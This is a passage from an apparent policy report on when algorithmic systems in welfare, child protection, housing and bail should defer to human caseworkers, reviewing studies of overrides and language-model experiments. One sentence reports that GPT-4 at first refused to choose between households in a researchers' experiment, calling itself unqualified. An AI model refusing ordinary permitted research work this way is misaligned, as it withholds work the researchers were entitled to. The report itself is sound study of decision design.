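A score changed the decision in only two of the discussions, both times towards investigating. One team planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, which might also have come from scratching. Another team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable with that decision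 and alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

The recordings come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so we cannot tell whether the caseworkers were right to discount the scores. But the transcripts show what information the caseworkers used that the model didn't have.

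### One neglect report and the five kinds of judgment

One of the 207 reports concerned a boy whose family was suspected of physical neglect and poor supervision. His score was 19. The team closed the report, and a caseworker argued that the score was inflated. She said she had heard nothing to suggest he was malnourished, he had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and he had eventually made it home from school that day. The published extract ends there, so some of what follows is supposition.

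**Weighing recorded facts differently.** Caseworkers reviewed a family's recorded history before every decision but evidently gave it less weight than the risk score did. A deferral rule can often catch this kind of disagreement. A second model, trained on past decisions, could predict what caseworkers would do with the same records, and the rule could refer any case where that prediction conflicted with the score. This seems feasible because the complex model that Pokharel and colleagues trained on the St. Louis records reproduced many decisions that the short trees had missed.

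**Knowing something that nobody recorded.** The model's data did not include the food, the soap or the journey home, but somebody had presumably told the agency about them, so a newer system could receive them too. Suppose instead that a caseworker remembered from an earlier case that the boy's aunt lived two streets away and fed him most evenings, and that nobody had written this down. His data would then be the same as those of a boy with no aunt, and no rule could tell the two apart.

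**Learning something from a meeting.** The team was deciding from a report. Someone who visited the boy might find him frightened, or find that the informant was pursuing a quarrel with his parents. A rule can catch some of these cases by referring any report that depends on one person's word, or on the word of a parent in a custody dispute. But it cannot identify the case where a nurse with an excellent record has made a mistake. The team in Douglas County had the same problem, because they closed the report without the visit that might have proved them wrong.

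**Choosing between values.** An investigation would intrude on a family that might only be poor, but without one a child might remain in danger. Two caseworkers could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about how much hardship justifies an investigation. The Douglas County tool could not have detected that conflict, because it predicted only whether a child would be removed from home and did not measure how an investigation might harm the family.

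**Judging that a rule should not apply.** The county did not require an investigation at any particular score. If it had required one at 19, the team would have had to decide whether to depart from the rule. A computer would have applied the rule without referring the case to a person, because there would have been no uncertainty to trigger a referral. Designers can list exceptions in advance, such as cases where the agency has already investigated the same allegation, but the deferral rule will miss any exception that nobody foresaw.

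The same test sorts the four Danish entries in the inventory, though some of them involve more than one kind of judgment.

| What the caseworker judges | Main kind of judgment | Could the system tell that a person is needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a man who has been out of work for eight years is ready for a job | Weighing recorded facts | Yes, because the file shows both the eight years and the classification "ready for work" |
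| Whether a client starting treatment for cannabis use must also apply for jobs | Judging that a rule should not apply | No, because the file shows ordinary sick leave |
| Whether asking for medical records now would cost the client's trust | Learning something from a meeting | Only if somebody has noted the client's reaction |
| Who is close enough to work to gain from a course | Knowing something unrecorded, and choosing between values | It could tell that places are short, but not whom the caseworkers have in mind |

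### Hard choices, and whether a system can recognise them

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that machines should recognise one kind of value choice, which she calls a hard choice, and hand it to people. In a hard choice, the options can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as when someone chooses between becoming a physician and becoming an architect.

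Allocating housing can involve choices like this. Suppose one transitional place is free, and it could go to the man in the worst condition of anyone on the list or to a young mother who would benefit more from it. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* likewise questions whether there is an objective answer in health care to who should come first, the worst off or those who would benefit most.

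It may seem that the two claims must simply be equal. Philosophers have a test for this, which considers what happens when one option gets slightly better. Write A for housing the man, B for housing the mother, and A⁺ for housing the man if he would benefit slightly more than we first thought:

if A = B and A⁺ > A, then A⁺ > B

If the two claims were exactly equal, the small improvement would decide the choice in the man's favour. But most people would find the choice as difficult as before, so the claims are not exactly equal.

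Chang distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty. When someone is uncertain which option is better, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin, but a coin flip is never appropriate in a hard choice. For a caseworker, the more practical difference is that she can often reduce uncertainty by asking another question, while a hard choice remains hard even after she has all the answers.

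In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says people can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, because the commitment gives them a new reason for it. She thinks machines cannot do this. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and her colleagues are building simplified "toy" models of the idea. In the recruitment example, software compares job candidates on set criteria and flags a hard choice. The hiring committee then decides which values matter most, and its answer helps shape the algorithm.

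Commitment is harder to justify in a welfare office than in a choice of career. Someone who commits herself to architecture is deciding about her own life, but a caseworker who commits herself to helping the worst off is deciding for two households that had no say in it. Her colleague may commit himself to the opposite. If a system referred every hard choice to whichever reviewer was free, similar households could be treated differently depending on who reviewed the case. That is a reason to settle recurring choices once, as policy, and refer only those the policy leaves open.

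Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current systems cannot recognise a hard choice because designers build them to optimise. The usual method multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results, so one option always scores highest unless there is an exact tie. Another method lists every option that cannot be improved in one respect without a loss in another. But that list can include pairs where the choice is obvious, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake.

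A model's uncertainty does not identify hard choices either. A model may give two options similar probabilities because information is missing or because the options are tied. This matters less for deferral than Wang suggests, since a case with missing information often needs a person too. Misplaced confidence is more dangerous, because a model trained on the decisions of an agency that always put the worst off first would assign a probability of nearly 1 to giving the man the place, and so would not refer the choice to a person.

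Wang suggests a possible solution, which is to run several models that weigh the objectives differently and treat disagreement among them as the sign of a hard choice. Suppose an agency scores each household from 0 to 10 on need and on expected benefit, and combines the two:

total = w × need + (1 − w) × benefit

The man scores 9 for need and 4 for benefit, and the mother scores 5 and 7. If the agency regards any weight on need (w) from 0.3 to 0.6 as defensible, it can run one model at each end of that range. The mother wins by 6.4 to 5.5 at 0.3, and the man wins by 7.0 to 5.8 at 0.6, so the system refers the case. Raising the man's benefit score to 4.5 changes neither winner, as it should in a hard choice, where a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the matter. But if the agency accepts only weights from 0.5 to 0.6, the man wins at both ends and nobody reviews the decision.

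So whoever sets the range of acceptable weights also decides which choices count as hard. Wang explores the scheme as a concept and has not tested it. He also doubts that people should take over every hard choice, since a self-driving car that kept handing control back would be dangerous. In casework, such a system could detect conflicts between values that its designers had thought to measure. In the neglect case, somebody would first have had to measure the harm an investigation might do to the boy's family.

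### What language models change

The Douglas County tool used only data from administrative records. A language model can also read the report itself, so it can use facts like the soap and the journey home. Models can do this well when the question is clear and the answer is in the text. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi used 41,332 police stops that lawyers had assessed for legality. Their best model, a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on these stops, identified illegal ones from the written narratives with over 90% accuracy.

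The model was right 95% of the time on the 85% of stops where it was most confident. If its overall accuracy was exactly 90%, it was right on only about 62% of the rest, so its confidence was a useful guide to which narratives a lawyer should read. But if a police officer invented the reason for a stop, a model that reads only the narrative cannot detect this.

Child welfare notes are harder. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes work with a large Canadian agency that worried it was keeping some families involved for too long. Caseworkers there agree with each family on a plan of activities, such as learning to control anger. The researchers gave Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, the case notes and planned activities, and asked whether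 each note showed progress. One researcher answered the same question for all 6,031 notes from 100 families, consulting agency staff about the unclear ones.

They compared the two sets of answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.60 in cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.40 in cases of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 in the longest cases. False alarms were the main problem. In the 233-to-387-day cases, the model flagged progress in 47% of the notes where the researcher had found none.

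Some of the errors had simple causes. If a plan said the family would work on its "support system", the model counted almost any mention of support. It also failed to connect a hospital's acronym with mental health treatment. Because the researchers had removed names to protect the families, it could not tell whether the right parent had done what the plan required.

Other notes were unclear even to people. One plan said the agency would get two separated parents to work with a family mediator. The parents were in such conflict that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself to arrange visits, which was not her job. Agency staff said management might not count this as progress, but that it could count because caseworkers often do such things to build trust.

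A deferral rule might also benefit from reading the notes in the longest cases. Over time, fewer of these notes related to the plan, because new problems had made it outdated. One parent, for instance, might be under house arrest and unable to visit the child. A system that detected that the notes no longer matched the plan could send the case to a supervisor for a new one. But Llama was less reliable in long cases than in short ones, so it would have been a poor choice for this.

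In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to prioritise homeless households. In one experiment, eight models compared ten pairs of households and chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing and which should get a shelter bed. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers called a choice vulnerability-oriented if it gave transitional housing to the household more likely to become homeless again, and outcome-oriented if it gave it to the household less likely to.

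When the models received only those predicted risks, each was highly consistent, with GPT-3.5 Turbo favouring the more vulnerable households and the other seven favouring better outcomes. When they received facts about the households without predictions, whether they favoured vulnerability or outcomes varied from pair to pair, as it had among members of the public in an earlier study. Yet a model that compared the same pair ten times tended to give the same answer, so an auditor who looked for contested cases by repeating the question would have missed most of them.

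GPT-4 at first refused to choose, on the grounds that it was unqualified. The instructions required a choice, and the researchers repeated the prompt until GPT-4 made one. In a deferral system, such a refusal would be a reason to refer the case.

The other experiment used real questionnaires from St. Louis, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Because the data were confidential, the researchers used two small models they could run themselves, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and deepseek-llm-7b-chat. Each model compared households two at a time, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. The researchers did this twice for each model and measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Llama's results ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 and DeepSeek's from 0.03 to 0.48. The models' rankings also correlated weakly at most with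 the two official scores used in St. Louis, with values between −0.20 and 0.22.

The disagreement with the official scores is weak evidence against the models, since those scores barely predicted which families and young people received housing. The differences between runs are more worrying, although each run compared only a random 40% of the pairs, which may explain some of the variation.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked into this with Llama-3-8B, a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size and Qwen2.5-7B. They separated instability between runs from contradictions within a run, where a model prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A. They measured the contradictions with a coefficient of consistency:

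ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of such circles and T_max is the largest number possible. Llama had the lowest rate of contradictions on all four datasets (three on homelessness and one from emergency departments), while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. Rankings became more stable as the number of households and comparisons grew, but the rate of contradictions stayed about the same, so an agency can't lower it by running more comparisons. Neither measure would detect a consistently biased model.

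In *Beyond Automation*, Pokharel (2025) plans to test whether a committee of language models would make more consistent decisions. If the committee simply votes, it may also hide the disagreements that Wang would treat as a reason to refer a case.

All of the tests on confidential files, even those from 2026, used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters because the researchers would not send clients' data to an outside company. Far more capable models exist, so these results do not show what language models in general can do with a case file. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests current general-purpose models, but on whether they can be a first point of contact for people who want or receive food benefits. That involves answering claimants' questions, which is a different task from noticing that a claim needs a person.

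### Limits that a better model would not remove

Many of the mistakes in these studies come from limits in the models' ability, and a better model would probably avoid them. It could learn what a hospital's acronym stands for and what "support system" means in a plan, and it should contradict itself less often. Designers should expect such mistakes to become less common.

Missing information is a different problem, and sometimes easy to fix. An agency that runs a model on its own computers could leave the parents' names in the notes. A language model could also ask the mother in the child benefit example where her son usually sleeps and why his school is in another town. Her answers would add the grandmother to the record, so the claim would no longer look like all the others.

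None of these studies tested a model that questions applicants. Such a model would probably succeed only partly, because someone has to think of the right question and the applicant has to be willing to answer it truthfully. A model can spot two statements that contradict each other, but even a more intelligent model can't use information that never reaches the system.

Some judgments also need someone with the authority to make them. A better model might accurately predict how the Canadian agency's managers would classify the caseworker who became a mediator, but her colleagues might still disagree, and only the agency can decide what its caseworkers' job is. Similarly, even if a model identified a clear case for setting a rule aside, someone with the legal authority to grant the exception would still have to do so.

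In American homelessness services, federal policymakers have already exercised some of this authority. Pokharel and colleagues explain that federal policy requires services to consider vulnerability when they allocate scarce housing. Given only the predicted risks, most of the models they tested tended to favor less vulnerable people. An agency that relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo for such choices and then upgraded to GPT-4 would have reversed its priorities without anyone deciding to.

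## Testing whether caseworkers' overrides improve decisions

Referring a case to a person takes up staff time and makes the claimant wait, so it is only worth doing if the person is likely to decide better than the system would. If an agency's caseworkers already receive recommendations, their overrides show only that they disagreed with the system. To know whether an override was right, the agency would have to know what happened afterwards and what would have happened if the caseworker had followed the recommendation.

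An evaluator can observe only the outcome of the decision that was made. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether he would have turned up in court, and a caseworker who sends a jobseeker on a course never learns whether he would have found work without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", exist to score a prediction against. The benefits estimated in St. Louis relied on a model to fill in such missing outcomes.

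Leaving out the cases with missing outcomes does not solve the problem either. If judges have any skill, the defendants they detained were riskier than those they released with the same score. An algorithm that would have released both groups looks safer than it is, because the records show outcomes only for the safer group.

### How random assignment fills in the missing outcomes

A better method is to compare decision-makers who received similar cases. Suppose an algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. We want to know how many of them would miss a court date or get arrested again. Three judges each receive 1,000 of these defendants at random.

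| Judge | Released | Missed court or arrested again | Rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| B | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| C | 900 | 126 | 14% |

Because defendants were randomly assigned to judges, the three groups should be about equally risky. The rate rises two points with every 100 extra releases, so a judge who released all 1,000 would presumably have a rate of 16%. The algorithm would also release all 1,000, so its rate would be the same.

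Suppose a fourth judge also releases 80% of her defendants but chooses them herself. If 14% of those she releases miss court or get arrested again, she has beaten the algorithm by two points. If we had counted only the known outcomes in the table, we would have put the algorithm's rate at 12% (292 of 2,400) and wrongly concluded that she did worse.

The comparison must hold the release rate fixed, because a judge can achieve a low rate of misconduct just by releasing very few people. The effect of her overrides is therefore

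Δ = M_judge − M_algorithm

where M is the misconduct rate among released defendants and both rates are for the same share of releases. If Δ is positive, her overrides made the decisions less accurate. The weak point of the method is the last step, from 90% of releases to 100%, which assumes that the trend continues in a straight line. This matters less if some judges already release nearly everyone in the group.

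### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed this method in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) to study bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. A tool scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judge could override it for any reason. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

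At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These results depend heavily on the random assignment. When Angelova and colleagues did not use it and instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could only conclude that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

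The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so the other information they used was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that the extra information only made their decisions noisier.

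The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had committed a serious violent offence. In a survey about money bail, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

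The finding that nine in ten bail judges did badly may not apply to caseworkers. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. A caseworker who meets her client has a better chance of learning something useful. The bail results apply most directly to an agency whose reviewers would decide after skimming a file.

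### Overrides at the Swedish employment service

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the method to caseworkers at Sweden's Public Employment Service. Most new jobseekers there book a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get. An algorithm predicts how likely they are to find work on their own within six months and recommends that they either search independently or join a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it. Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. About 13.5% of these decisions went against the recommendation.

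The main measure is the conditional employment rate, which is the share of people searching independently who get full-time work within six months:

conditional employment rate = P(employed | independent search)

If programmes are for people who would struggle to find work alone, caseworkers can be judged by how often the clients they did not send to a programme find work, because good targeting leaves the most employable people to search for themselves. Suppose two caseworkers each have ten programme places and 100 clients, 55 of whom could find work alone. The first gives nine of her places to people who could not find work alone, so 54 of her other 90 clients find work (60%). The second gives all ten places to people who would have found work anyway, so only 45 of his other 90 clients do (50%).

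This comparison must also hold fixed the share of jobseekers who search independently. If the Swedish caseworkers had followed every recommendation, 91% of jobseekers would have searched independently and 56.6% of those would have found work. In fact, 87.4% searched independently and 56.5% of them found work. The employment rates are nearly equal even though the caseworkers used more programme places, which should have raised the rate among independent searchers by removing more of the least employable people. At equal shares, the overrides lowered that rate by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm.

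The algorithm was not hard to beat. By the agency's own figures, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly when random classification would have got 57% right, and the agency replaced it in 2023. Assigning jobseekers by its ranking raised the conditional employment rate by only 1.8 points compared with assigning them at random. The caseworkers were therefore about half a point better than random. (One sentence in Rambjer's text puts them half a point below, but the results table and the subtraction both put them above.)

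### When a policy serves both need and benefit

These tests measure caseworkers against the algorithm's own target, which is a serious problem when the policy has other aims. The Swedish government wants the employment service to prioritise people at high risk of long-term unemployment, but also to raise employment overall. These aims can conflict because the people who most need a programme are not always the ones who would gain most from it. Angelova and colleagues could largely set this problem aside because bail judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but they point out that it arises in criminal sentencing and college admissions.

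Rambjer values a programme place with the same kind of weighted sum as in the housing example:

value = α × (1 − p₀) + (1 − α) × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ is the person's chance of finding work alone and p₁ is the chance with the programme. The first bracket is need, the second is benefit, and α is the weight on need. Suppose there is one place and two clients:

| Client | Chance of work alone | Chance with the programme | Need | Benefit |
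|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Erik | 50% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

An algorithm that ranks people by need gives the place to Anna. Erik searches alone, so the expected conditional employment rate is 50%, and the expected number of jobs is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. If a caseworker overrides this and gives the place to Erik, the conditional employment rate falls to 20%, but the expected number of jobs rises to 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90. So an override that scores much worse on Rambjer's first measure can still put more people in work. Under the formula, Anna should get the place if α is above one third, and Erik if it is lower. The agency has to choose α because it cannot be derived from outcome data.

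The conflict would disappear if people less likely to find work without help always benefited more from a programme, because ranking them by need would then also rank them by benefit. Earlier research generally finds larger effects for people at higher risk, but it mostly compares broad groups, and Rambjer thinks the pattern is unlikely to hold for every individual.

Rambjer therefore ran a second test, on total employment. If caseworkers were overriding the algorithm to help people like Erik, clients of caseworkers who override often should be more likely to find work, whether or not they joined a programme. Instead, going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. Within 12 months the estimated loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant, although cumulative earnings were still about 3% lower.

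This answers much of the objection. The caseworkers cannot, on average, have successfully traded need for benefit if they ended up with less of both, at least in the first six months. Rambjer suspects that they tried to make this trade but misjudged who would gain. The evidence for this is from cases where a caseworker kept someone out of a programme because she thought they had a high chance of finding work. Those people did 6.8 points better than the benchmark for random assignment, so poor prediction may not explain the whole shortfall. But caseworkers had to record a reason only for certain overrides, and few gave this one, so it is weak evidence of what the others intended.

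Twelve months may also be too short to judge a training course, because people often search less for work while in a programme, which lowers their employment at first. Rambjer found that most of the loss came from which clients the caseworkers chose rather than how many they sent to programmes, so this delay is probably not the main explanation, though it could still hide a later gain.

The two tests also did not cover everything that caseworkers must consider. In 448 of the overrides with a recorded reason, the client sat on a company's board, and in another 295 the client was already getting help from an organisation financed by employers and unions. Either fact makes a person ineligible for a programme. These clients did much worse than the benchmark when they searched alone, so on the first measure a caseworker who applied the eligibility rules looks like a poor judge of need. In 195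 cases the client had declined the programme, and employment was 32 points below the benchmark. Caseworkers should take clients' wishes into account, even though they may overrule them. Such cases are too few to explain the overall result, but a designer who ignored the recorded reasons would misread these cases.

The overrides did narrow the gap in programme access between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of Swedish-born people, a wider gap than Rambjer thinks their employment prospects justified. Caseworkers changed these shares to 15.3% and 12.7%, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Overrides lowered employment among Swedish-born people and did not measurably change it among immigrants. Rambjer counts the narrower gap as a gain in fairness. That is debatable, because equal access is worth less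 if the extra places go to people whom the programme seems to set back. Caseworkers also reversed a smaller gap between men and women and widened the one between older and younger jobseekers.

### Child protection workers with a score and without one

Bail judges and Swedish caseworkers did worse than an algorithm would have done alone, but this does not show that people use algorithms poorly in general. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran an experiment with child protection teams in another Colorado county, which used a risk score much like the one in Douglas County. The experiment covered 4,681 children, and teams could look up the score only for households chosen at random.

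Grimon and Mills measured harm using the kinds of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect. Hospital records exist whether or not anyone investigated the family, so the agency's decision did not affect whose outcomes they could see. An index of six kinds of visits was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries were 21% lower, though this estimate was less statistically certain (p = 0.068).

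Yet the teams did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. As in the Douglas County transcripts, they did not simply follow the score. They seem to have used it as a summary of the family's history, which left more time to discuss the new allegation. Their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children without scores, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. An auditor who checked only whether decisions moved closer to the score would have concluded that the tool was useless.

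Grimon and Mills also think the teams considered both the level of risk and the benefit of another investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. This is the same distinction as between Anna's need and Erik's benefit, but here the workers seem to have handled it well.

The experiment shows that the score helped the workers, but it is less clear how much the workers improved on the score alone. Some reports legally require an investigation whatever the score, so Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. When workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would not have, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without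 the investigation. This assumption favours the algorithm, yet workers with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions, though the difference was not statistically significant. The near tie is therefore some evidence for keeping people involved. The algorithm alone would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the score did.

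An earlier study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examined what workers do when a score is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault replaced some facts about families with zeros, so hotline workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others.

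The workers could still look up the correct records, so they may have been catching errors in the data rather than using knowledge no machine could have had. The check on their decisions also has a selective labels problem, since nobody knows which of the uninvestigated families would have received services. In a later paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova added that the fault had not affected families at random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways. They confirmed that workers rarely decided against an investigation because of a mistakenly low score. But workers seemed somewhat inclined to go along with a mistaken flag that required a supervisor's approval to close the report, though only 41 reports had such a flag, too few to be sure.

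These workers were best at catching scores that were too low. A deferral rule that automatically closed low-scoring reports would have prevented the workers from seeing many of the families with those mistaken scores.

### Experience and the quality of overrides

The Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had always worked with a score would be as good at noticing a wrong one. Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* gives some reason for concern. At a child abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions tracked the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even for reports with similar scores.

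A worker who overrides the score more often is not necessarily better at overriding it. In Sweden, caseworkers who beat the algorithm overrode it less than those who did not, and had about the same experience and pay. The better and worse bail judges had also served for a similar number of years. If an agency appointed its longest-serving staff as reviewers, they would probably be willing to disagree with the system, but the agency would have little assurance that they were right to.

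### What to measure before choosing whom to defer to

Designers should first write down the policy's aims and choose an outcome to measure each one. Where possible, these should be outcomes recorded for everyone, such as earnings or hospital visits. The agency should decide how much weight to give need relative to benefit before it sees any results, or people will be tempted to pick the weight that makes their preferred arrangement look good.

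The most direct test is to try deferral itself. For a type of case in which either decision would be lawful, the agency could refer a random half to people, let the system decide the other half, and compare the outcomes. This would measure what referral adds, and reviewers would face the same selection of cases as they would under the finished rule. None of the studies above did this, because people saw every case in all of them. The Swedish agency did something similar when it evaluated a coaching programme by randomising the recommendations for jobseekers whose scores were close to a cutoff. Such a trial also helps to measure benefit, which cannot be inferred from a prediction of need. In child protection, where a wrong decision can be fatal, it would be safer to randomise only who sees the score, as in Colorado.

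Pooled results can hide where people are useful. In Colorado, nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated reports, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The inventory of judgments is a good source of types to compare. Overrides that grant something and overrides that refuse it also need separate figures, since a caseworker may be good at spotting people who need help and poor at spotting people who don't. But the number of types has to stay small. Even with 130,705 decisions, Rambjer could not tell whether overrides into programmes did more or less damage than overrides out of them.

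Measuring individual workers is harder still. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each and released roughly 500 of those defendants. With a misconduct rate of around 16%, chance alone could move a judge's rate up or down by about three points, which is more than the average effect of the overrides. The Swedish caseworkers had about 147 decisions each, so their margin is nearly nine points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, but warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify which ones. Rambjer's 20% is also uncertain. To reduce the effect of chance, Rambjer pulled each caseworker's estimate towards the caseworkers' average, which was below the algorithm's, and this may have hidden some caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm.

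A ranking of individual reviewers would therefore mostly reflect luck. Comparing groups is more realistic, such as reviewers who interview the claimant and reviewers who only read the file, or teams and individuals. Agencies should assign cases to the groups at random and count each case under whoever first received it, even if a colleague took it over. Otherwise, the best workers may look bad because they accept the hardest cases.

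If reviewers do no better than chance on some type of case, the agency should find out why before it automates those cases. The reviewers may lack a fact that someone could easily collect, or they may be pursuing an aim that nobody measured.

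## Deciding what to do about rule-bending

Some of the judgments in the inventory are examples of rule-bending, which means knowingly departing from a rule in a particular case, usually to help the person concerned. The Danish caseworker who registered drug treatment as sick leave did this, and so did Lene's caseworker, who asked for too few job applications.

A system that applies rules exactly ends rule-bending in every case it decides, at least if its data come straight from a register or a check-in desk, where no caseworker can adjust them. Even if an agency automates sanctions only to save time, people whom caseworkers used to spare will start losing money. Before that happens, the designer should find out whom rule-bending helps and what it achieves, then decide which parts of it to keep.

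### Rule-bending, discretion, error and corruption

Suppose a jobseeker who misses an appointment loses two weeks' benefit unless he was ill or at a job interview. A caseworker marks one man's absence as excused. What she has done depends on her reason.

| Why she excuses him | What it is |
|---|---|
| He had a migraine, and she decides that a migraine counts as illness | Discretion within the rules |
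| She misreads her calendar and thinks he was at an interview | Error |
| He has paid her | Corruption |
| He was at the hospital with his daughter, which she knows the rule does not excuse | Rule-bending |

The file shows an excused absence and no sanction in each case, so an auditor cannot count cases of rule-bending from the records. The auditor has to ask what the caseworker knew and whom she meant to help. A caseworker who wrongly believes the rule covers hospital visits has made an error, even if she meant to be kind. A caseworker who excuses a man to avoid the paperwork of a sanction is harder to classify. She takes no bribe, but she is bending the rule for her own convenience, and Lipsky's overloaded workers had strong reasons to do the same.

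### Who benefits

Rule-bending doesn't show up in files, so researchers study it by asking people about invented clients. In *Rule bending on the frontlines of public service delivery*, Hansen (2020) registered a plan for such an experiment with Danish social workers. Each would read about three fictional clients, one at a time, and rate on a 10-point scale how willing they were to sanction each one. A computer would randomly draw eight facts about each client: age, civil status, length of unemployment, work experience, type of previous job, reason for losing it, earlier sanctions, and whether the client's own caseworker thought the client was motivated.

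Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. It varies many traits at once and measures the effect of each by comparing two averages:

effect of motivation = average rating of motivated clients − average rating of unmotivated clients

Because the computer assigns the traits at random, any difference beyond chance must come from motivation.

In results published in 2022, Hansen analysed 1,210 responses from 407 unemployment caseworkers. The caseworkers were less likely to sanction clients who seemed motivated, had more work experience or had no earlier sanctions. Hansen calls this a paradox because welfare is usually for people in need, yet stronger clients are more likely to escape sanctions. A client with a long work history is more likely to keep his benefit than one who has hardly worked, though the second will probably find it harder to replace the money.

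In the registered design, the description of a client as "motivated" was a colleague's opinion. If caseworkers go easier on clients whom a colleague vouches for, then one person's impression of a client can influence another person's decision, as the label "aggressive" did in the Copenhagen job centre.

Schmidt, Bernards and van der Pas (2025), in *Breaking the rules, but for whom?*, asked 58 professionals in Dutch social welfare teams how willing they would be to break a rule to benefit clients described as differing in effort, need and reputation. All three factors made the professionals more willing to break a rule, and need had the largest effect. The professionals gave 424 answers, or about seven each, so the researchers could compare answers from the same person and did not have to worry that some people are more lenient than others.

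The two studies may differ because they asked about different decisions. Hansen's caseworkers had to say whether they would punish someone who had disobeyed, which raises the question of blame. Halling, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deservingness at the Frontline*, note earlier findings that frontline workers spontaneously judge whether claimants are responsible for their own situation. The Dutch professionals had to say whom they would break a rule to help, which makes need more natural to consider. Lundin and Häggblom (2022), in *Deservingness and street-level decision-making*, likewise found that Swedish employment officers would spend more working time on jobseekers in greater need.

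The designs differ too. None of Hansen's eight facts stated directly how badly a client needed the money. Long unemployment may suggest need, but it may also suggest that the client isn't trying, so need was unlikely to emerge as the strongest factor. Effort did earn clients some leniency in both countries. The Dutch ranking comes from only 58 professionals and might not hold up in a larger study.

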